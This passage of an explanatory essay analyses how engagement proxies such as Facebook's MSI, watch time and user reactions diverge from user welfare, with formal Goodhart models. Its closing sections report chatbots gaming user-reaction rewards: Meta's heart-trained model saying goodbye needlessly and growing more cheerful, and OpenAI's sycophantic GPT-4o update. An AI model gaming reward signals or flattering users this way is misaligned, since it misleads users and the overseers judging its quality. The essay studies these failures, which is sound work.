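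Zuckerberg's condition protected MSI, Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction, after his staff had given him reasons to doubt what this count of comments and reshares was measuring. By 2020 Facebook's data scientists had warned that MSI ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and a survey of 100,000 users had found no improvement in well-being. Protecting MSI could have been a way of pursuing the announced goal, but only if the measure still tracked that goal.

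### The "bad for the world" model

A second decision from 2020 is easier to interpret because Facebook tested two strengths of the same fix. That November, The New York Times reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Employees trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and used it to demote those posts.

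The strong version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. Facebook counts each opening as a session, and executives watched the number of sessions closely. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This weaker version left more objectionable posts in the feed than the strong one had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook launched it.

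Facebook treated sessions as a constraint and reduced bad posts as far as that constraint allowed. It would have chosen the strong version if it had cared only about reducing such posts, and concern for sessions alone would have given it no reason to launch either version.

The choice may be defensible. A drop in visits is some evidence that people liked the feed less, and users can be wrong about what is bad for the world. But a short test can exaggerate how much a demotion reduces use, as YouTube's test with "trashy" videos did at first.

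### Why some metrics can block a launch

Both of Facebook's decisions fit a simple rule:

$$\text{launch if}\quad \Delta B > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta M \ge -\tau$$

Here $\Delta B$ is the improvement in whatever the team is trying to fix, $\Delta M$ is the change in the protected metric, and $\tau$ is the largest loss that leaders will tolerate. The rule limits losses in $M$ rather than maximizing it, but other teams usually have targets for raising $M$. If the company accepts every change that raises $M$ and rejects any that lowers it by more than a little, the service will drift towards whatever increases $M$.

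A good reason to keep $\tau$ small is that losses accumulate across launches. If 150 launches each lowered some metric by 0.1%, the total loss would be about 14%, and no single team would feel responsible.

To block a launch, a metric also has to show a clear change in a test. Suppose a change to the ranking lowers sessions per user by 0.1% and raises average satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations. A test as precise as the one Bakhshi and colleagues ran at Meta would easily detect the loss. A survey with 10,000 answers in each group would detect the gain only about one time in nine. Even executives who valued both metrics would usually see a definite loss and no measurable gain.

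So a company can end up protecting sessions over satisfaction without anyone deciding that sessions matter more. OpenAI faced a similar imbalance in 2025, when it overrode some testers' misgivings and launched a sycophantic chatbot model that had done well in A/B tests. A company could reduce the problem by collecting far more survey answers, or by deciding before the test how many sessions it would give up for a given reduction in harm.

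### Time spent at Meta

Time spent is the hardest case to judge, because Meta says it stopped setting goals for it. In 2015 the company aimed to increase time spent by 12%. In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a lawsuit by a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded him that he had told Congress he didn't give Instagram's team goals for increasing time spent.

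Zuckerberg replied that the company had set such goals earlier, and that he had then decided to focus on "utility and value instead", according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). Lanier showed the jury documents from later years in which "milestones" for daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. That 15% increase is more than the company had aimed for in 2015.

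Still, the milestones may have been projections for Instagram as a whole rather than goals for its teams. A company that sells advertising has to forecast how much people will use its apps, and Zuckerberg distinguished between expecting more use and asking a team to produce it. His testimony was about what teams must achieve, so it and the record of the milestones can both be accurate. But a projection can work as a target if managers have to explain why they missed it.

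It would be more useful to know whether Instagram would launch a change that made people happier but reduced their time on the app by, say, 2%. Neither the testimony nor the milestones show this. Records of proposals that lowered time spent, and of what executives did with them, would be much better evidence.

Meta's main reply is that time spent is a sign of value. Zuckerberg called it a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, and Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) quotes his "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable. Lanier asked whether people also do things more when they are addicted. Zuckerberg said this could be true but he didn't think it applied to Instagram.

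He reasonably assumes that people spend more time when they get more value, but a company that uses time as a proxy has to infer value from time. That inference can be wrong because time can also rise for other reasons, as it did when Facebook turned off its ranking.

Zuckerberg also disputed that Meta profits more the more it maximizes time, and said teenagers bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue. That weakens the idea that Meta wanted teenagers' time for immediate profit, but not the idea that it wanted to retain them for the long run. One exhibit from the states' later trial in Oakland, as described by The Next Web, is an internal study of users aged about 10 to 12, titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones". According to California's lawyer, Meta had found that the younger children started, the better. If so, a teenager could be worth a lot to Meta even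 if advertisers pay little to reach her now.

### What the 2026 verdicts establish

In March the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in causing Kaley harm. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

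Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, whatever a company was trying to maximize. A service that ranked purely by user satisfaction could be negligent if it ignored a foreseeable danger to children, while good enough protections could keep a service from being negligent even if it ranked by time spent. The jurors therefore didn't have to decide whether Zuckerberg was right that Instagram had dropped its goals for time spent.

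The punitive damages are more relevant to the companies' objectives. California law allows them only for conduct worse than carelessness, such as consciously disregarding other people's safety, so the jury's recommendation suggests that it thought the companies knew about a risk and went ahead anyway. But the recommendation doesn't show which metric the companies were protecting, and the verdict concerns harm to one person.

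A New Mexico jury found that Meta had endangered young users in violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $375 million (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). In August a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026)). Another New Mexico jury later found that the company had willfully lied 26 times, about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). This last verdict is a reason to be wary of Meta's public statements in general, but it isn't a finding about the company's ranking or launch tests.

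The Oakland trial might have produced a more detailed ruling, because the jury was only advisory and the judge would have decided liability herself. The trial began on August 18 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

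### A limit on time from outside

The settlement restricts Meta's pursuit of time spent, though it doesn't establish what the company's objective was. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Teenagers will also be able to choose a non-personalized feed. These are hard limits, so Meta can't make exceptions to increase sessions.

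The settlement's terms leave the ranking formula largely unchanged. A teenager whose daily use rises from 40 minutes to 46 never reaches the two-hour limit, so Instagram could still meet a milestone like the one Lanier showed the jury. The limit mainly affects heavy users, who are probably the ones most at risk. Critics quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) object that infinite scroll and the default algorithms remain.

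An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, state officials may learn a good deal about how Meta's protections perform while the public learns very little.

The deal also reflects a commercial reason for protecting time spent. Meta (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules and make matching payments, Meta's limit will fall to one hour per app and the night block will grow from six hours to nine. About $5 billion of Meta's payment depends on what those rivals do. Meta benefits from conditions that bind its competitors, but the argument has some merit, because a company that limits use when its rivals do not may lose users without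 reducing the total time they spend on social media.

### "Unregretted" time on X

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said that its goal is to maximize "unregretted" time. In January 2025 he complained that negative posts were increasing the time people spent on X but not their unregretted time, and he promised to adjust the algorithm. Unregretted time is a better goal than watch time because it excludes time that people regret, but it requires X to find out what they regret.

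The ranking model in Twitter's 2023 code release predicted ten things, all of them actions, such as liking a post, replying to it or playing half of a video. None was a survey answer. The weights for three of those actions compare with the August 2026 release as follows:

| Predicted action | Weight in April 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

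The 2023 formula also gave 75 points to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and subtracted 74 for negative feedback such as blocking the author or asking to see less. These negative terms were its closest measure of regret, but they miss a lot of it. Someone who spends an evening arguing with strangers and regrets it the next morning may have written thirty replies without blocking or reporting anyone, and the formula would count that evening as a success.

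Since then, the basic reply weight has fallen from 27 to 10 times the weight of a like. That is a step towards the stated aim if people often regret their replies. But the 2026 code adds a large bonus for replies to mutual follows, and its model makes about sixty predictions, so the two sets of weights aren't fully comparable.

Published weights also show the ranking formula but not the test for launching changes to it. X could choose its weights by running experiments and asking users what they regretted, and regret would then influence the feed without appearing in the code. Outsiders can't see which results led X to choose a reply weight of 5 over 13.5, or whether a fall in total time spent would have stopped the change. The code therefore gives good reason to doubt that the formula measures regret, but little information about whether anyone at X measures it.

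### YouTube's search for "quality watch time"

YouTube tried to build a better goal into its company metrics. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company had introduced two new metrics in the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including time reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify viewing that did more than keep people on their phones. In February 2019, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, had written about focusing more on "responsible growth".

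According to Bergen and Shaw's unnamed sources, both metrics affected search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations. But YouTube still hadn't decided how to calculate quality watch time, while total watch time only required adding up minutes. Until a company agrees on a definition of quality, nobody can show that a new feature reduced it or reject the feature on those grounds.

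Viewers' ratings wouldn't have solved the problem. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Organized groups can also push ratings down, as viewers did when they disliked YouTube's 2018 year-in-review video to protest company policy. YouTube therefore relied partly on human reviewers, who are slower and more expensive than counting minutes watched but can tell when a video about the moon landing calls it a hoax.

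Bergen and Shaw don't report any launch that YouTube blocked because of one metric or allowed because of the other, so this case is weaker evidence than Facebook's decisions in 2020. YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics and didn't say whether it had abandoned watch time.

### Launches that went ahead at a cost

Companies sometimes accept losses in metrics they care about. YouTube accepted a large loss of views in 2012, and Facebook a loss of time spent in 2018, but in each case leaders had just replaced the metric that was about to fall. At Facebook, Zuckerberg had changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact. An announced goal can therefore change what a company launches, as long as the company also changes the metric that teams have to protect.

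The civic and health fix of spring 2020 is a better counterexample, since MSI was still in force. Facebook may have accepted it because it reduced MSI only slightly. Suppose civic and health posts generated a tenth of all MSI, and removing the downstream term reduced MSI by 5% on any post it affected. Removing the term from only those posts would lower total MSI by 0.5%, while removing it from all posts would lower it by 5%. By Zuckerberg's standard, the larger loss would be "material" and the smaller one would not. YouTube may have accepted the demotion of borderline videos in 2019 for the same reason, since they were a small share of viewing.

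Some decisions don't seem to depend on a metric. Meta consulted 18 outside experts about Instagram filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, and all of them raised concerns, according to Lanier. Zuckerberg testified that the evidence of harm wasn't strong enough and that he had a "high bar" for limiting people's expression. Meta let users create the filters but didn't recommend them. Nothing in the reported testimony shows that the filters raised engagement, though a sceptic could suspect that engagement was the real reason for allowing them.

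Facebook's treatment of politics is the hardest case to reconcile with a fixed veto. Sixteen months after the briefing, the company expanded its tests of giving predicted comments and shares less weight when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook's researchers had been describing those downsides since 2018. By 2021 users were also asking for less politics, and the company faced criticism over people's use of Facebook to organize protests before the attack on the US Capitol that January.

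## Formal explanations of why the proxies failed

Companies had reasons for choosing the proxies that later caused trouble, since viewers usually click on videos that interest them and people comment on posts from friends they care about. Mathematical models show that a reasonable proxy can still mislead if it contains errors, leaves out something people value, or records choices that people regret. The remedy depends on which of these problems caused the failure, so it matters how well each model fits what happened on the platforms.

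### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a post's score $M$ is the sum of its value to the user, $G$, and an error, $X$:

$$M = G + X$$

Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems, puts clickbait "entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". In this notation, clickbait is a post with a large $X$.

Let $G$ and $X$ be independent and standard normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A high score is then as likely to come from error as from value, so on average each contributes half. A post that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. In general:

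$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\; m$$

The post will be worth less than its score of 4 suggests, but the top-scoring post is still the best choice, and a post that scores 6 is better still. Normally distributed errors of this sort explain why highly ranked posts are worth less than their scores suggest, but not why pushing a proxy further would make things worse.

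A proxy can stop being useful under strong selection if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting only very high scores eventually gives items no better than average, because nearly all of those scores are high due to error.

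A simple example shows the turn. Suppose the errors are standard normal for 99% of posts but ten times as spread out for the other 1%, perhaps because the model has seen few posts like them. (This mixture isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it behaves similarly over the range shown.)

| Score | Expected value if all errors are standard normal | Expected value if 1% of posts have much larger errors |
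|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The score in the last column still has a correlation of 0.58 with value across all posts, so it would look like a good proxy in a check on ordinary posts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can safely be when using a proxy. For a bounded goal and a common kind of heavy-tailed error, they suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means selecting at least about the top half. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

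X shows users roughly the top 1% of its candidates, and one platform's survey predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 with real answers. If this rule applied to feeds, ranking would be useless or worse, yet ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than a chronological feed does. Platforms' errors are therefore probably much less extreme. One likely reason is that most value functions add up probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the failure they describe. Facebook's downstream term, which predicted an amount of later activity, had no such limit. Misinformation was especially common among reshares, as the model predicts, but nobody has published the distribution of that term's errors.

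These results mostly assume that errors are unrelated to value. On Facebook, "angry" reactions and shares were much more frequent on misinformation, so the formula probably overrated some of the worst posts the most. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence. If value and error are both normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected value of an item that scores $m$ is $\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, an item that scores 4 has an expected value of −1. But score and value are then negatively correlated among ordinary posts too, so a modest survey would reveal the problem.

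The heavy-tailed example is more worrying. The largest errors tend to occur on the least valuable items, and as the score rises, expected value falls to its minimum instead of returning to the average. When error and value aren't independent, predicting the damage requires knowing which items tend to get the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail of the errors is.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

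*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can diverge from a goal into four kinds. The noisy score with normal errors is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for its errors. Predicted survey answers fit this description, since the video that a weak prediction ranks first out of 100 is only slightly better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, because a designer who knows how large the errors are can discount the score. It matches Goodhart's law itself only loosely, because ranking by a weak prediction doesn't make the relationship between the prediction and the goal collapse. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about this kind of error.

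In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases unlike the ones where people observed the relationship. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it normally occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A score can have a 0.88 correlation with quality and still be highest for the worst output, so an optimizer that picks the highest score will always choose that output. Comments on Facebook are a plausible real example. A few comments under a baby photo usually come from friends, while BuzzFeed's post about white people drew arguments among strangers. The example is an imperfect match because Facebook had little evidence that comments measured meaningful interaction even in ordinary cases.

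Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Instagram's daily digest is close to this, because many of the people who clicked would have seen the same stories anyway. It is not an exact fit, because Meta raised the click rate partly by selecting who received the digest, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selection from intervention.

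Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Engagement bait is a good match, since people who beg for likes in their posts produce what Facebook was counting. However, they wanted readers and weren't trying to harm Facebook, so "adversarial" is a strong word for them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also finds the category too broad to be very useful.

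These kinds of failure overlap. A misleading thumbnail on YouTube is extremal because it is an extreme case of a clickable image, and adversarial because somebody made it to get clicks. The distinction still helps in choosing a test. An A/B test that measures the company's actual goal can expose regressional, extremal and causal failures, but it will miss most adversarial ones because producers respond only after the full launch.

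### Leaving out things people value

A proxy can also fail without containing any error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an optimizer a proxy that depends on only some of them. In their content-ranking example, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources, such as users' attention, force trade-offs. The optimizer continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

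If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

That alone doesn't make the designer worse off, since the gains might be worth the losses. The main theorem gives conditions under which they aren't. Suppose that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level $u$, the states that are feasible and worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set.) Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, continued optimization eventually pushes the total value down to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

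Suppose there are two attributes, engagement $E$ and quality $Q$, neither of which can be negative. The total value is $E+Q$, the resource limit is $E^2+Q^2 \le 100$, and the proxy is $E$ alone.

| Engagement (the proxy) | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The total rises until engagement reaches about 7.1, then falls and ends below where it started. A company that tracks only engagement would see progress throughout.

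YouTube's watch-time objective fits the setting well, because it left out both accuracy and regret. But the theorem predicts more damage than has been observed. Facebook's MSI metric left out general well-being, yet a six-month holdout found no difference in well-being. This may be because ranking can only choose among posts that people have already written, and because no platform has optimized its proxy completely.

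Attributes also don't always conflict. YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos ended up raising watch time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system can improve two attributes at once only if it hasn't yet reached the resource limit. A company that chooses features using short tests may stay well below that limit for years.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related result for AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. They adapt the economists Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of workers with several tasks. Under five assumptions, any optimized agent puts too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. This suggests the problem is harder to eliminate than if it came from a single badly chosen metric, although too little effort doesn't necessarily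 cause harm.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses an earlier definition under which a proxy is "hackable" if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) for which it ranks the worse one higher. The paper points out that meeting this definition doesn't show whether the policy an optimizer ends up with is good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires that optimizing a correlated proxy give a worse result than some reference policy.

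YouTube's click objective was hackable in the weaker sense, because it scored five failed attempts to find a video higher than one successful attempt. Whether engagement ranking meets the stricter definition depends on the reference used for comparison and on what people value.

### When people do things they regret

The explanations so far treat a person as having one set of preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models each user as having an impulsive side, which reacts to one item at a time, and a reflective side, which decides whether to visit the platform. It treats the reflective side's judgment as the user's welfare.

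Let $v$ be the average value of an item while the user still wants more, and $W$ the value of what she could do elsewhere in the same time. After each item, her reflective side wants another with probability $q$, and the item hooks her impulsive side with probability $p$, which the paper calls "moreishness".

She gets what she came for during the first $1/(1-q)$ items, on average, and gains $v-W$ from each. Once she has had enough, she can leave only when an item fails to hook her. She therefore sees another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs her $W$:

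$$\text{items per visit} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{welfare per visit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If her expected welfare is negative, she stays away. With $v=3$ and $W=1$, the results are:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 5 |
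| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Two of the changes double engagement from 5 items to 10. One doubles the user's welfare and the other halves it, but a test that measures only session length would give the same result for both. Retention reveals harm late in this model, because the user stays while her welfare falls from 10 to 1 and then suddenly leaves.

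Longer visits can also leave a user worse off even if she isn't impulsive. If $q$ rises to 0.9 but the average value of an item falls to 1.5, she sees 10 items and her welfare is again 5. This happens when she watches a long series of instructional videos but one short video would have been enough. YouTube's viewers in 2011, who tried video after video to find one fight, may have been in a similar position.

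The model may also explain why activity rose before it fell in Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms. But it assumes users know in advance what a visit is worth, so it can't explain why the decline took so long. Presumably people learn slowly from disappointing visits. The model also leaves out producers and the effects of posts on anyone but the viewer.

The basic model also assumes that people's tastes are fixed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose stated preferences drift towards what she has already seen. They drew 100,000 recommendation algorithms at random and scored each with a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the algorithm ranked highest by the measure scored only 986 on that goal, while the best available scored 56,539. Much of the gap comes from the scoring rule, which gives enormous credit for an almost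 exact match. Still, the simulation shows that a measure based on a wrong assumption about how users change can rank a terrible system highest.

### Remedies

The natural response to omitted attributes is to add them to the formula. With four attributes, and the total value and resource limit defined as before, fully optimizing a proxy that sums one, two, three or all four of them gives a total of 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20 respectively. Each addition raises the total, but any attribute still omitted ends at zero.

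An extra measure of the same thing can also reduce noise if its errors are independent of the first measure's. When the average of two such scores is as rare as a single score of 4, the post's expected value is about 2.3 instead of 2. Comments and reshares may have correlated errors, because an infuriating post attracts both, so a survey answer is probably a more useful addition than another form of engagement.

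*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a division of misspecified rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, which covers mistakes other than missing terms. Facebook's weight of 5 points for an "angry" reaction was a misweighting error. Using comments to represent meaningful conversation was an ontological error because it substituted one concept for another. Judging a change by two weeks of data is a scope error. The paper proposes training a system against a set of plausible proxies so that it can't exploit the flaws of just one.

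Limiting optimization helps whenever value rises and then falls, as in the mixed-error and two-attribute examples. The Meta formula that used people's predicted likelihood of returning limited optimization slightly, because its bonus was fixed and extreme predictions received no extra bonus. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a much stronger case for limits. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any fixed, outcome-based objective produces catastrophic results, while constraining its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable ones. The right amount is hard to find because the proxy keeps rising both before and after value peaks.

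The form of the limit also matters. When developers train a chatbot to score well with a reward model, which predicts how good a response is, they often add a penalty for departing from the original chatbot's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could behave normally almost all the time but very rarely produce a response with an enormous, mistaken score. Its average score would be high and its penalty tiny, but its responses would be no better than before. The two open-source reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, which makes this failure less likely for those models.

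The remedy for inconsistent preferences is to ask users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* suggests comparing satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction first rises with longer sessions and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. A platform could also ask how long people wanted to stay. In the 10-item visit with moreish content, the user wanted only 5 items. But minimizing unwanted time would be a poor objective, because someone who never visits has none. Partnership on AI proposes paying a panel of users to answer questions frequently, which would also show how their opinions change as the algorithm adjusts. None of these methods measures harm to people outside the panel.

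Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prefer to keep omitted attributes from changing and to update the proxy regularly. At each update, the designer should target the attributes where a little more of the limited resource would add the most value. In the two-attribute example, the designer should target engagement at first and switch to quality once engagement passes 7.1. A company may therefore have been right to adopt an objective that it later abandoned. Clicks may have been a sensible target for YouTube when few people had found anything to watch.

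Updating the objective guarantees improvement only if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer intervenes. The designer must also be able to see the attributes the objective omits and be willing to act on them. Facebook was still protecting MSI in 2020, well after its researchers had begun to doubt it.

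## Chatbots trained on user reactions

Chatbot developers also have to combine several imperfect measures into one score. Unlike a feed's score, which ranks existing posts, this score shapes what the chatbot writes. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each described what happened when they added users' one-click reactions to the score.

### Training with several rewards

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on an enormous collection of text to predict text. Developers next train it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company tries to reward, including answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and answers that users like. In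 the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum of these scores, like a feed's value function.

Many of these scores come from reward models, which developers have traditionally trained on the judgments of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Reactions from ordinary users are far more plentiful and show what those users like, but they are the same kind of proxy as likes and comments.

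### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because they correlated with retention. They compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

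The comparison controlled for how many prompts people wrote on the first day and how often they generated images. But people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would improve retention.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They checked it against A/B tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. This is very accurate, at least for versions that hadn't been trained to earn hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because people seldom give them hearts.

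The team then trained three versions of the chatbot. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
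| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase raises them from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million replies. The change in training also affected the other 998,720 replies, which received no heart.

Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Meta trained its helpfulness model on pairs of replies with a standard method in which only the difference $d$ between two scores matters. Under this method, the chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring reply is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. By a rough calculation from the averages, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply to that of the most heart-driven version about 56% of the time. This is a noticeable loss, though a user might not detect it in a single conversation.

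### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Users often give a chatbot's message a heart as they leave, for example when it wishes them a good day. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this pattern. This is close to causal Goodhart, because training raised the metric through farewells, which accompany satisfaction but don't cause it.

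The version with the largest heart weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues found that these goodbyes were most common when a prompt was unclear or contained no instruction. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts. Even if saying "bye" itself doubled the chance of a heart, raising its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. More of the gain probably came from the chatbot's tone. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may have preferred a warmer chatbot, in which case not all of the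 28% gain was reward hacking.

The published results of the live test don't include retention, although hearts were chosen because they correlate with it. A chatbot that ends conversations early could lower retention. If the heart ratio is the share of replies with a heart, and the correlation were entirely causal, the extra 0.028 percentage points of hearts would raise the odds of a user staying by only about 0.02%.

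The researchers suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint:

$$\text{maximize } r_{\text{heart}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{help}} \ge h$$

A reply's helpfulness score, $r_{\text{help}}$, would have to reach $h$ before its score for predicted hearts, $r_{\text{heart}}$, counted. The researchers expect the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in answer to a greeting. In their experiment each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not penalize a needless farewell on a prompt from the heart set. The constraint would fix this, but only for faults that the helpfulness model can recognize. The researchers found that trying several weights and avoiding the largest effectively limited the problem.

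### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known case of training on user reactions is its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to replies. It also added fresher data and changed how the company handled memory.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose among many candidate versions of ChatGPT. The company tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on some users in an A/B test. The standout was a version that employees called HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. By then, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

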